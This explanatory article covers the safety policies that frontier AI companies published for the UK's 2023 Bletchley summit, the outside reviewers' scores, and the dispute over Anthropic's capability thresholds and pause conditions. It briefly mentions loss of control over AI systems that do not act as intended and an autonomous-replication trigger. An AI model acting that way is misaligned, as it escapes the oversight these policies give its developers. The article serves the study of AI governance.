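# The AI safety policies that frontier developers published at the UK government's request in 2023

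## What the UK government asked in 2023, and who answered

In September 2023 the UK government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies ahead of the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting it hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Seven companies answered: Amazon, Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models), Google DeepMind, Inflection (a start-up with a chatbot called Pi), Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (the developer of ChatGPT). Six published on 27 October. The same day, the government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a paper listing 42 suggested practices in nine areas. Companies were not required to answer or to follow any of the practices.

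The request concerned frontier AI, which the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defined as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Officials planned the summit around misuse, such as using a model to help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems that do not act as people intend. They left bias, misinformation and mass automation to other national and international bodies, although by 27 October the government had added "societal harms" to its description of the summit's subject. The companies also covered different risks from one another, and some wrote as much about fairness as about catastrophe.

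### From the White House commitments to the September letter

The seven companies had already made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. They promised to have outside experts test their models and to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that let whoever holds them run and alter a model. They also promised to reward people who report weaknesses, develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, and prioritize research on the risks AI poses to society. Some of the wording was loose. On openness, for example, Meta's response (2023) quotes a commitment to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments".

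Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, told Parliament in a written statement that formal preparations for the summit began on 4 September (Parallel Parliament, 2023). She listed five objectives, the third of which was to discuss what individual organisations should do to make frontier AI safer. She also wrote to the companies in September.

Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) appears to reproduce the letter's questions, as each section opens with a request in the government's voice. These questions were more specific than the one-line summaries that the government later published. On capability scaling, Donelan's department asked for any "draft or enacted policy documents" on how a company manages increasingly capable models, including the conditions under which it would consider further deployment or development unsafe. It also asked for response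 times on vulnerabilities and misuse, and how companies measured whether their monitoring for misuse worked. On vulnerabilities, Amazon committed to "quickly investigating all reports" but gave no response time.

The letter probably covered nine areas, although Google DeepMind (2023) wrote that the Secretary of State had asked about seven. It is unclear why, since Google DeepMind's own table of contents covers all nine subjects in the government's final list, two of them under a single heading, and adds a section called "AI for Good". Amazon's questions fall under nine headings. Anthropic noted in *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) that it had also sent its nine answers in a letter of 5 October, so the list had nine subjects at least three weeks before publication.

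Anthropic sent its answers 22 days before the government's overview of safety practices appeared, and Meta's response is dated 20 October. Donelan nevertheless told Parliament on 9 November, in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), that the companies had published their policies in response to the overview. The companies were working from a set of questions. They may have known much of the overview's content, since the government wrote that it had engaged with companies, research institutes and civil society throughout the drafting, but this does not show that they saw the final list of 42 practices before they wrote.

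The training data question in Amazon's response covers how a company collects, curates and controls access to data, and mentions privacy, copyright and bias. But the published paper focuses on finding and removing training data that could give a model dangerous abilities. A company could therefore answer the question fully without addressing that practice.

### Nine areas and 42 practices

The government arranged the paper by area, with a summary, some background and a numbered list of practices for each.

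| Area | In plain words | Practices | Subject of a July commitment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | Deciding in advance which risks require which safeguards, and pausing if the safeguards are missing | 7 | No |
| Model evaluations and red teaming | Measuring what a model can do or tends to do, and attacking it as an adversary would | 4 | Yes |
| Model reporting and information sharing | Telling governments, other companies, users and the public about models, risks and incidents | 3 | Yes |
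| Security controls including securing model weights | Keeping thieves and insiders from taking or leaking a model | 8 | Yes |
| Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | Giving outsiders a way to report flaws | 3 | Yes |
| Identifiers of AI-generated material | Using watermarks and similar signals to show that content came from AI | 3 | Yes |
| Prioritising research on risks posed by AI | Studying the risks and sharing the findings | 4 | Yes |
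| Preventing and monitoring model misuse | Detecting and stopping harmful use | 6 | No |
| Data input controls and audits | Checking training data for harmful material | 4 | No |

Six of the areas, with 25 of the practices, covered subjects from the July commitments, and the other three, with 17 practices, were new. Even in those six, the government wanted far more detail than the White House had obtained. The July text had companies work toward sharing information, while the UK paper lists things to tell governments before a training run starts: the computing power the company plans to use, a description of the data, evidence from smaller models that the run is not too dangerous, and a justification for going ahead.

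Capability scaling was the largest addition. The government suggested that companies assess the risks before developing a model and again before deploying it, set thresholds for the risk they will accept, and commit in advance to specific safeguards at each threshold. If a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready, the company should be prepared to pause training or reduce access. The government also suggested that thresholds rest on testable observations, precise enough that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had met one. It conceded that the science of testing models was too young for this to work reliably, and advised companies to set their thresholds low and use other evidence as well.

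A single practice can contain many recommendations. The one on outside evaluators has eight, including that evaluators should have enough time, be able to fine-tune the model (train it further), and have access to versions without safety measures. Whether a company that follows three of the eight "meets" the practice is a matter of judgement. The 42 practices also vary in difficulty. They include conducting research to advance AI safety and preparing to halt a training run.

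The government called the paper a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies and wrote that it "should not be read as government policy that must be enacted". It said that companies would be best placed to decide which practices applied to them, and that some measures "may ultimately prove technically infeasible or undesirable". In its press release of 27 October, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, the government went further and stated that nobody had yet established best practices for frontier AI.

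Others soon treated the government's list as a standard. In the same press release, Adam Leon Smith of the professional body BCS said the practices set "a new bar for research and development". Fifteen reviewers then scored six of the responses against the 42 practices and gave them between 48% and 82%. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, published the results through the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge and described the list as best practice that companies "should be following". The government had not gone that far. A company that passed over a practice in October 2023 broke no promise, and a gap in its response may mean either that it did not follow the practice or only that it did not mention it.

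The list itself also drew criticism. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants an indefinite halt to progress towards AI more capable than humans, thought most of the requests reasonable but found some things "glaringly missing". In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), he proposed a panel of independent actuaries to estimate the risk that each company imposes on everyone else, so that the public would not have to take the companies' word for it. The government paper does recommend outside evaluators and external verification, but it leaves the companies to arrange both.

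### The seven responses

The government's press release named six companies. Inflection's response is dated 30 October, and MIRI called the company "a late addition" the next day. By 9 November, Donelan was counting seven companies. The government's index page, also titled *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), links to all seven responses, though its listed publication date is still 27 October. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, has plain-text copies of every response except Anthropic's. Its editors label the copies unofficial and warn that footnotes and tables may be missing.

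Anthropic published its nine answers on nine pages of its website, where they remain. Its answer to the hardest question, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, summarised the Responsible Scaling Policy that it had published on 19 September. That policy set graded safety levels and committed Anthropic to pause if its safeguards did not keep up with its models. None of the other five companies that the Cambridge reviewers scored had published such a policy.

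OpenAI (2023) wrote a single document of a little over 2,000 words. It is strongest on tests that OpenAI had already run on GPT-4, its leading model at the time, and on plans for two new research teams. OpenAI was still preparing its policy on capability scaling. The text has changed since publication. In October 2023, MIRI quoted OpenAI as calling that policy a "Risk-Informed Development Policy", but the same sentence in the AGORA copy has "Preparedness Framework".

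Microsoft (2023) wrote roughly 7,000 words and began each section by noting which of its July commitments it addressed. It asked readers to consider its response alongside OpenAI's, because OpenAI developed the frontier models in Microsoft's products. For capability scaling, it referred readers to OpenAI's unfinished policy and described a joint board that reviewed the two companies' most capable models before release. Microsoft announced the response in a shorter post, *Progress with our AI commitments*.

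Google DeepMind's response is about 12,000 words long. Much of it describes committees, reviews and security systems that Google already had. When discussing future models, Google usually says it is "exploring" measures. Matthew Gray, who read the responses closely for MIRI, found that Google spent a good deal of the response reassuring readers that it is an experienced company, but was also willing to name catastrophic risks, such as AI helping someone make a bioweapon. Gray noted that Microsoft never mentioned such dangers.

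Amazon began its response with its recommendation engine, warehouse robots and drones before turning to Titan, the family of language models that its cloud division was then offering to selected customers. The most detailed sections cover physical and digital security. On capability scaling, Amazon wrote that Titan posed no added safety risk compared with access to the internet alone, and that researchers still needed a shared definition of "capability". The Cambridge reviewers called the response "quite short", although the copy in AGORA is more than twice as long as OpenAI's.

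Meta's answer focused on Llama 2, an open-weight model, which people outside the company can download. It described its tests of Llama 2 and listed the guides and papers it had released with the model. Elsewhere it relied on the July commitments. A passage calling them "an important first step" appears almost word for word in four sections, and the entire answer on monitoring misuse is "See response above."

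Inflection (2023) covered the nine areas in fewer than 2,000 words. It wrote that its safety team was independent of its product teams and could delay a launch, that it had worked with mental health professionals to test how its models handled sensitive conversations, and that it wanted an international panel on AI safety modelled on the one for climate change. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of the staff, and the company turned to selling AI services to businesses. The UK government still listed Inflection among the sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Those commitments included a promise to publish a safety policy of the kind Anthropic had written. The December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists twelve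 companies that had published one, including the other six companies that responded to the UK government in 2023 but not Inflection.

### Telling specific statements from vague ones

The companies' statements fall into four groups, according to what an outsider could check. This is a more useful way to compare such different documents than length or tone.

OpenAI reported a past action when it wrote that "before publicly releasing GPT-4, external red-teamers tested the model". It then named the risks they tested for and described what they found. Anyone can compare such a report with other accounts of the same event, but the report does not commit the company to doing the same for its next model.

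A description of current practice covers what a company routinely does. Amazon wrote of its software developers that "no one person can check in code without inspection by another engineer". This claim is specific because it describes a control that either exists or does not. Few people outside Amazon can see whether it exists, so others have to base their trust on audits, or on the absence of an incident that would show otherwise.

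A checkable promise is a statement about future conduct with an action, number, date or condition that lets an outsider tell whether the company kept it. Inflection, for example, had been running a small, closed scheme that paid researchers for finding flaws. It wrote, "We intend to open up this bug bounty program more widely to the public," and set a deadline of the end of 2023. An outsider could therefore check on 1 January 2024 whether the programme was open.

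A statement of intention also looks ahead, but it contains nothing specific that the company could fail to do. "We intend to participate in cross-industry information sharing programs," Amazon wrote, without naming a programme or a date. Inflection used the same verb, so the verb alone doesn't determine how a statement is classified. Phrases such as "we are exploring" and "we are developing" also count as statements of intention, despite the present tense, unless the company says what it will produce and when. Much of what Google DeepMind wrote about frontier models is of this kind.

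Some statements fall between the groups because they are much firmer than statements of intention, but outsiders must rely on the company for the facts needed to check them. OpenAI planned to give one of its new research teams "20% of the compute we had secured by June 2023", compute being the processing power that AI work requires. The number and date make this look checkable, but only OpenAI knew how much compute it had. Anthropic's commitment to pause has a clear condition, but Anthropic itself would judge whether that condition had been met.

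Specific details in a policy may also be unimportant. Gray pointed out that one company's highest stated reward for reporting a flaw was $15,000 and another's was $20,000, and asked whether the difference mattered. Gray argued that a written policy offers little to evaluate unless the company refuses the request outright or says something plainly foolish, and that a serious judgement has to draw on the company's track record and its other statements.

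## How outside reviewers scored the answers in 2023

The first news coverage focused on the fact that the companies had published their policies. LBC's *ChatGPT maker among AI firms to publish safety policies in transparency push* (2023), for example, presented the release much as the government had, as a step towards openness. Two groups of outside reviewers then both published rankings of the responses within four days. The Cambridge team checked each response against the government's 42 practices, while Nate Soares and Matthew Gray of MIRI judged the quality of the policies. Both groups ranked Amazon fifth and Meta last, but they disagreed about OpenAI.

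### How the Cambridge team worked

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues used a spreadsheet to score each company on each of the 42 practices. A company received 2 points if its response met the practice, 1 if it "maybe" met it and 0 if it did not, for a maximum of 84 points. The team converted each total to a percentage and then to a grade. A score of 90% or more was an A, 80% to 90% a B, and so on in steps of ten down to an E, with an F for anything under 50%.

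Fifteen people did the scoring, including the paper's nine authors. They drew on structured expert elicitation, a family of methods in which several experts judge a question separately, discuss their reasons and then combine their judgements. At least two people independently assigned and checked each score. The paper does not report how the team settled disagreements or how often they arose.

The Cambridge team quickly scored six companies on 42 practices, giving 252 scores in all. The government published its paper on Friday 27 October, and MIRI was quoting the team's results by the following Tuesday. The team called its work a rapid review and asked for criticism and more detailed analyses. It also shared its spreadsheet so that readers could change the scores and see the effect on the totals. It did not score Inflection, which answered late.

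The published results were percentages. If each company's total was a whole number of points, its percentage matches only one total, and that total limits how many practices the company can have fully met.

| Company | Score | Points out of 84 | Grade | Practices fully met, out of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 69 | B | 27 to 34 |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 63 | C | 21 to 31 |
| Microsoft | 75% | 63 | C | 21 to 31 |
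| OpenAI | 74% | 62 | C | 20 to 31 |
| Amazon | 58% | 49 | E | 7 to 24 |
| Meta | 48% | 40 | F | 1 to 20 |

A "maybe" earned half marks, so the same score could reflect a wide range of practices fully met. Anthropic could have reached its 69 points by fully meeting 27 practices and possibly meeting the other 15, or by fully meeting 34, possibly meeting one and failing seven. It therefore fully met between 64% and 81% of the practices. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues wrote that no company was "meeting more than 82% of best practices", but 82% is Anthropic's share of the points. A company with an ambiguous statement on every practice would have scored 50%, slightly more than Meta.

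Only one point separated OpenAI from Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Changing a single "maybe" to "meets" would have produced a three-way tie, so the order of these three companies isn't meaningful. The highest and lowest grades were almost as sensitive to small scoring changes. Anthropic would have had a C with two points fewer, and two more would have brought Meta to the border between F and E. The larger gaps are more reliable. Amazon was 13 points behind OpenAI, and scorers would have had to change their ratings of at least seven practices to close that gap.

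### How the weighting affected the ranking

Every practice counted equally, so an area's weight depended on how many practices the government had divided it into. Security had eight practices and carried 16 points, while vulnerability reporting had three and carried 6. The government never said that security mattered more than twice as much as vulnerability reporting, and it wrote that its processes "are not listed in order of importance".

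The effect is clearest for capability scaling, which carried 14 of the 84 points. A company that wrote nothing about when it would add safeguards or pause could still have scored 70 points, or 83%, which is more than any company received. Yet the Cambridge paper's conclusion called the publication of scaling policies "a particular priority".

If each of the nine areas had counted equally, Anthropic's lead would probably have been smaller. Capability scaling would have counted for 11% of the total instead of 17%, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues wrote that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI lost points mainly in that area. Anthropic lost points mainly on training data, which would have counted for slightly more. Meta would probably have gained too, since it lost points mainly in security and misuse monitoring, two of the three areas with the most weight.

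Meta's lost points on security and misuse raise a question of fairness, because Meta gives away the weights of its Llama models, and a developer that does so cannot monitor how other people use the model or withdraw it later. The Cambridge reviewers acknowledged that this touched on an "emotive debate". Even with full marks in both areas, Meta would have finished behind Anthropic, though it might have overtaken the other four companies. The two areas carry 28 points together and Meta lost 44 in all, so it lost at least 16 points elsewhere, while Anthropic lost only 15 across all nine areas.

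Meta came first in a Stanford transparency index that Fortune (2023) reported on three days before the companies published their policies. The index covered ten developers and one leading model from each. Meta's Llama 2 scored 54 points out of 100, which Fortune still counted as a failure. The index scored how much each developer disclosed about its model, including how the model worked and how people used it. Meta's guides and papers on Llama 2 probably raised its score. Meta's results in the index and the Cambridge review are compatible because the two measured different things, and neither is a general ranking of how safe the companies were.

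### Whether the policies were good

Soares read the responses quickly and filled gaps with what he already knew about the companies. He concluded that none of the policies met a threshold of "basic sanity / minimal adequacy" and that he would give every company an F, although "some get a much higher F grade than others". Soares believes that any technical progress towards AI more capable than humans is unacceptably risky, so he would have failed any policy that let a company continue. He wanted developers to keep their models at the current scale unless they could show a need to go further, whereas the companies planned to keep scaling by default, and the most careful of them named conditions for stopping.

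Soares gave every policy an F, but he also ranked them. Gray, who had read the documents more closely, gave his own ranking in the same MIRI post.

| Company | Cambridge team | Soares | Gray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 (tied) |
| OpenAI | 4 | 2 | 1 (tied) |
| Google DeepMind | 2 (tied) | 3 | 3 |
| Microsoft | 2 (tied) | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Meta | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Anthropic came first or joint first in all three, and again in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The main disagreement is over OpenAI. The Cambridge team took points off because OpenAI had not finished its scaling policy. Soares and Gray knew this too, but gave OpenAI credit for taking the most serious risks seriously. Gray thought OpenAI's plan to solve the alignment of superhuman AI within four years was "wildly unrealistic", but he admired OpenAI for making a prediction that could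 turn out to be wrong, and wanted other companies to do the same. The Cambridge method could hardly reflect such a distinction. All six companies met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety", so each received the same 2 points for it. The Cambridge team suggested that the government had worded this practice too broadly.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, also thought OpenAI deserved second place. In *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, written after the summit, he responded to a set of scores that appear to be the Cambridge ones and agreed with the rest of the order. He complained that OpenAI's document committed the company to nothing and contained no numbers, but he gave weight to its past conduct, including more than six months of testing and adjustment before it released GPT-4. He also covered Inflection, which the other reviewers had left out, and said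 its response had "no content."

Soares and Gray at first disagreed about whether Google DeepMind or Microsoft should rank higher. In an early draft, Soares favored Microsoft because it seemed to be hiding less, while Google DeepMind seemed to be steering the discussion towards short-term problems of bias. Gray replied that Google DeepMind's answers were as good as Microsoft's or better in all nine areas. Soares then moved Google DeepMind slightly ahead, persuaded by the contrast between its mention of bioweapons and Microsoft's supposed silence on such dangers.

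Gray was wrong about Microsoft on this point. Microsoft (2023) wrote that outside experts would test its new and highly capable models for dangerous capabilities, "including related to biosecurity and cybersecurity". This is one sentence in a long document and concerns models Microsoft might train in future, so Gray's broader impression that Microsoft concentrated on ordinary security may still be fair. But the argument that settled the dispute was partly mistaken. Soares also kept part of his earlier judgement in the published post, writing that Microsoft came close to paying lip service to the right priorities, or perhaps just managed it, while Google DeepMind offered "low-content corporate platitudes".

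Gray had his own complaint about Google DeepMind's discussion of monitoring. The company described using logs from AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, to measure the benefits to researchers. Gray had expected to read whether anyone was using AlphaFold to design harmful proteins. A reviewer who checks only whether a company mentions monitoring could give Google DeepMind credit for this answer, but one who considers the purpose of the monitoring would not.

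Gray also assessed security and safe deployment separately, while the Cambridge total combines them into a single percentage. Safe deployment means releasing a model without letting it cause a disaster or help someone else cause one. Gray found Anthropic and OpenAI the most serious about deployment, but he doubted that either could match the security of Amazon, which has long experience protecting data. He was less sure about the teams at Amazon that developed AI.

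Gray thought the documents gave reviewers little to evaluate without a track record, so he was interested in Soares's proposal for independent actuaries. The actuaries would estimate a company's risk, and governments could use the estimates to decide whether the company may continue at all. In principle, governments could also charge the company an insurance premium and pay the money to the people at risk. Outsiders would then have a figure for the danger itself, but in 2023 there was no agreed way to estimate it.

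### Objections to the Cambridge scores

Cambridge reviewers used the label "best practice", which was too strong for what the government had called a menu. Comparing the companies' policies did fit the purpose of the government's paper. The UK government wanted it to help people "understand, interpret and compare frontier companies' safety policies", and described it as a guide to "what good policy might look like".

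The scale also had no way to mark a practice as not applicable. The government wanted safeguards to be proportionate to a model's capabilities, and Amazon had argued that Titan posed no added risk. Mowshowitz accepted, on a charitable view, that Amazon was not building frontier models and did not yet need such policies, but he cited reports that its safeguards were inadequate even for its existing products. Amazon's 58% may therefore reflect weaker models as well as weaker policies.

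Microsoft's score has a similar problem, because the Cambridge team separately scored two responses that Microsoft wanted people to read together. The team wrote that Microsoft lost marks on capability scaling because it "simply refers" to OpenAI's unfinished policy. But Microsoft had also written that the two companies had jointly defined capability thresholds that trigger a review before a model's release. It did not say what the thresholds were, so the marks may have been right even though the explanation was incomplete.

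The companies had answered Donelan's letter, but the reviewers scored them against the government's paper, and the letter and the paper probably differed on misuse. Meta and Google DeepMind both used "post-deployment monitoring for patterns of misuse" in their headings, which suggests that the phrase came from the letter. In the government's paper, the final heading was "Preventing and monitoring model misuse", and one of the practices under it was to prepare for the worst cases by making it possible to roll back or withdraw a model quickly.

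None of the six companies met that practice, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues. Google DeepMind mentioned rollbacks only as a measure it was considering for riskier models. Other companies may have had plans they saw no reason to describe. The mismatch probably lowered every company's percentage. It is less likely to have changed the order much, since all six received the same request, and Anthropic came first despite answering three weeks before the paper came out.

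The reviewers may also have given more credit for publishing a policy than for its content. They wrote that Anthropic did particularly well on capability scaling "as the only company to have yet published a policy". They did consider content, criticising OpenAI for not making clear whether its policy would set thresholds in advance, attach safeguards to each one and prepare the company to pause. But Anthropic's policy had gaps on the same subjects. *Responsible Scaling*, a paper for the think tank IAPS (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024), compared the policy with the government's guidance and recommended that Anthropic and other companies define risk thresholds that others could verify. Mowshowitz thought the policy had firm conditions for releasing a model but lacked firm commitments to pause training.

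Mowshowitz also objected to grading "on a curve one answer at a time". He considered the scaling policy the only one of Anthropic's documents that counted and described the company's other answers as diplomatic words for a conference. Under the Cambridge method, at least 55 of Anthropic's 69 points came from areas other than capability scaling. Some of those points may still rest on the scaling policy, which also covers security and testing, but a company could clearly earn a high total from general statements. In the reviewers' defence, outsiders cannot judge an unpublished policy. In *On the UK Summit*, Mowshowitz called the publication of the policies "an excellent development" because people could now compare the companies and push for better.

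The last objection concerns who did the scoring. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues described the 15 scorers as researchers in AI safety, governance, risk, foresight and forecasting, and some of them remained anonymous. The list of backgrounds includes a practitioner or researcher in language model security, but no specialist in open-source software or civil rights. The team also wanted a "race to the top" between companies and concluded that regulation was necessary. However, it did not choose the criteria, and anyone who disputed a mark could change it in the spreadsheet. A shared outlook is more of a problem when comparing the reviews. Soares, Gray and Mowshowitz were also worried about catastrophic risks from AI, so their agreement with the Cambridge team that Meta belonged near the bottom is weaker evidence than the same verdict would be from people who did not share that concern.

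## Capability thresholds and conditions for pausing

In October 2023, only Anthropic had published a policy on when it would add safeguards or stop. By the end of 2025, every company that had answered the UK government had one, except Inflection, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had revised theirs.

### What the government wanted companies to decide in advance

The UK government wanted the first risk assessment to come before training, because someone could steal a dangerous model that its developer had never released. The assessment would cover unlikely but severe harms and draw on tests, earlier models and expert forecasts.

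To set a threshold, a company first names an outcome it wants to avoid, such as releasing a system that significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks. It then picks a testable observation to stand in for that outcome, such as a success rate on a fixed set of hacking tasks. Observers could agree on the success rate but disagree about whether it meant a significant increase in risk. The government expected such gaps between the observation and the outcome, and asked companies to narrow them over time. In the meantime, a company could set a lower "buffer" threshold and act before a model reached the level that worried it.

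Once a company had added the safeguards for a threshold, it would assess the remaining risk, since the safeguards might be too weak. The right safeguards also depend on what the company plans to do next. Training a model further, using it internally, selling access to it and giving it internet access carry different risks, and a company that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. The government therefore suggested starting with small or reversible releases.

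To prepare for a pause, a company would warn customers that they might lose access and plan how to limit the disruption. It would inform the authorities when a model met a threshold and again before release. The government also suggested that the board approve the policy, that named individuals be responsible for key decisions, and that outsiders be able to check that the company was following the policy.

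### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic (2023) based its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. The Responsible Scaling Policy covered only catastrophic risks, which Anthropic defined as large-scale devastation directly caused by a model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| Level | What the model can do | Main requirements in September 2023 |
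|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe (a chess program, for example) | None |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliably to add much risk | Basic security, training to refuse harmful requests, tests for signs of ASL-3 |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows low-level autonomy | Stronger security before training, intensive expert red teaming before release |
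| ASL-4 | Not yet defined | Anthropic must define the abilities and tests before it trains an ASL-3 model |

Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). Its policy treated the danger of possessing a model separately from the danger of letting people use it. Anthropic would stop training if the required security measures were not in place, but would only delay release if protections against misuse were missing.

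Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that a model of the same ability would have needed if training methods had not improved. The tests were meant to trigger early, leaving a sixfold buffer in effective compute below the dangerous level. A model just below the trigger at one check could grow fourfold before the next check, and by a further factor of 1.5 during testing, before it used up the buffer. This calculation depends on Anthropic having measured the buffer correctly, and the company conceded that nobody could yet establish the upper limit of a model's abilities.

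If a model triggered a test and the security measures for the next level were ready, Anthropic would activate them and continue training. If they were not ready, it would pause and investigate. For a model close to the next level, training would resume only after Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed the level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. If Anthropic decided that the test had been too cautious, it could write a new one, revise the policy and continue. The board had to approve any revision after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who elect some of Anthropic's directors, but it did not need any outsider's agreement.

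Only one of Anthropic's two triggers for ASL-3, early signs of autonomous replication, came close to the government's standard. A model would meet it by reaching a 50% success rate on tasks listed in an appendix, which anyone with the results could check. The other trigger was a "substantial" increase in misuse risk compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic was still developing the tests for it with biosecurity experts and acknowledged disagreement about which threats to measure.

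Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from the baseline for measuring risk, so that a rival's dangerous release could not make Anthropic's own models look harmless. It allowed one exception to its limits. After consulting governments, it might loosen them substantially if a "clearly bad actor", such as a rogue state, was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

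Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep access to existing models. In its answer to the UK government, the company argued that this arrangement would reward safety work, because solving the safety problems would let it resume scaling. It hoped that other developers would adopt similar policies and start a "race to the top".

### What the other six companies wrote

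Google DeepMind came closest to an alternative design. Its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) described a system the company was "exploring", in which it would assign each frontier model a risk category before training, based on the model's expected performance with some margin for error. During training, staff would check that the model was not doing much better than predicted. After training, they would apply the safeguards for its category, which only an expert committee could relax.

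This design has an advantage over Anthropic's because its stricter safeguards would apply from the start unless somebody made a case for removing them, whereas Anthropic's applied once a test had found a warning sign. However, Google DeepMind did not define the categories or name a result that would stop training. Its Responsibility and Safety Council, made up of senior leaders, could recommend whether a project should continue, but the company did not say what would lead the council to recommend stopping.

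Google DeepMind also gave two reasons for caution about fixed thresholds. It said that deciding what counts as "safe enough" is a normative decision that someone must make legitimately, and that developers may start optimising for a test once it becomes a target. These difficulties are real, but they apply to any threshold, and the government had already suggested using other evidence alongside tests.

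OpenAI promised a policy covering cybersecurity, persuasion, chemical and biological threats, and autonomy. It avoided the word "scaling" in the policy's name because better algorithms can make a model much more capable without making it much bigger. OpenAI used the name *Risk-Informed Development Policy* when it announced its new team, *Frontier risk and preparedness*. That name was still in the company's response when MIRI quoted the response on 31 October 2023, but it later changed. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) uses a third version, "Responsible Development Policy".

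OpenAI published the finished policy as the Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, so it changed the response after 31 October, most likely when it adopted the new name or later. The exact date is unclear because AGORA doesn't say when it collected its copy. That copy is still dated 26 October 2023, which makes the new name look older than it is.

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint review board, the Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft wrote that the companies had set up its processes in 2021. Staff gave the board a record of the risks they had found in a model, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. Microsoft then did its own safety review of any product that used the model.

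According to OpenAI, the board had to approve any decision by OpenAI or Microsoft to deploy a model above a certain capability threshold, but it did not decide whether to train one. The companies had this check before any government asked for one, although it covered only half of what the government wanted. Outsiders could not tell which models were above the threshold. OpenAI called GPT-4 the first eligible deployment, and Microsoft said the board had reviewed "several frontier models", so any others must have come after GPT-4.

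Microsoft also supported an international licensing system for highly capable models, under which regulators could assess how companies identified and managed risks. The proposal was more demanding than anything the UK government had suggested, though none of Microsoft's own commitments in this section depended on such a system.

Amazon shared no policy on when it would pause development. It judged its Titan models against access to the internet alone, much as Anthropic used search engines and textbooks, but did not say how much added risk would make it hold back a model. It also argued that greater capability does not necessarily bring greater risk, and that researchers needed ways to provably restrict what an AI does with its abilities. It did not say what it would do while these research questions remained open.

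Meta's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) contains no threshold or condition for pausing. It cites ten years of safety research, the company's work on Llama and the White House commitments, which it says struck "a reasonable balance" between present concerns and future risks. Meta looked forward to discussing at the summit what changes the next generation of AI might need.

Inflection's *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023) barred the launch of any model that failed the company's internal evaluations. The standards for these evaluations restricted harmful information, hateful conduct and explicit content, among other things. Inflection also promised to scale up its models in phases and check their safety at each phase, but did not say what result would prevent it from moving to the next.

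### The dispute over Anthropic's promise to pause

Critics of Anthropic's policy argued that it would never make the company stop training. Training could resume once Anthropic had installed the listed security measures, which the company was confident it could do. One critic compared the policy to OpenAI's promise to spend a substantial share of its computing power on alignment research while training its next model, which might be expensive to keep but did not commit OpenAI to pausing. Others doubted that the measures would be so easy to install. Traders on a prediction market estimated a 35% chance that Anthropic's security commitments would make it pause for at least a month.

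Another objection was that Anthropic had not defined the fourth level, ASL-4, and could meet its obligation to do so by publishing a loose description and some general plans for controlling a model at that level. The policy did not specify how much evidence of safety Anthropic would need before building such a model.

Defenders replied that a conditional pause should work this way, because it encourages companies to finish their safeguards early so that they don't have to stop. They accepted that Anthropic had only promised to define ASL-4 later, but thought it better to set rules one level at a time than to guess at safeguards for systems nobody had built. In an October 2023 essay, *RSPs are pauses done right*, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger argued that campaigners for a general pause had no coherent policy, while a responsible scaling policy offered a concrete one that tied further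 scaling to test results.

A critic replying to Hubinger's essay said a clear commitment would name specific tests for specific abilities, a score at which the company would stop, a score at which it could resume, and reasons to believe the safeguards would work. Anthropic's policy met this standard only in part. It gave a list of tasks and a score for the autonomy trigger, and its security measures were fairly specific, but it gave no score for the misuse trigger and none of these details for ASL-4. Critics were therefore wrong to treat the whole policy as vague, but right that it was vague about the most distant and potentially worst risks.

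The two sides also disagreed about the burden of proof. Under the policy, Anthropic would continue by default until its tests showed danger. Critics wanted developers to demonstrate safety first, as companies in other high-risk industries must, and feared that governments would copy the weaker rule into law. One defender agreed that the burden should probably fall on those who want to scale, but said researchers might be unable to gather evidence about the safety of stronger models without building them.

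Paul Christiano developed the idea of such policies with ARC Evals, a group that tested models for dangerous abilities and later became METR. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, he wrote that governments that shared his view of the risk should already be adopting rules that would often lead to temporary pauses. He expected company policies to help bring about effective regulation. On this view, a voluntary policy is worth having even if its pause condition is weak, as long as lawmakers build on it and do not treat it as a substitute for regulation.

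### How far the policy met the government's guidance

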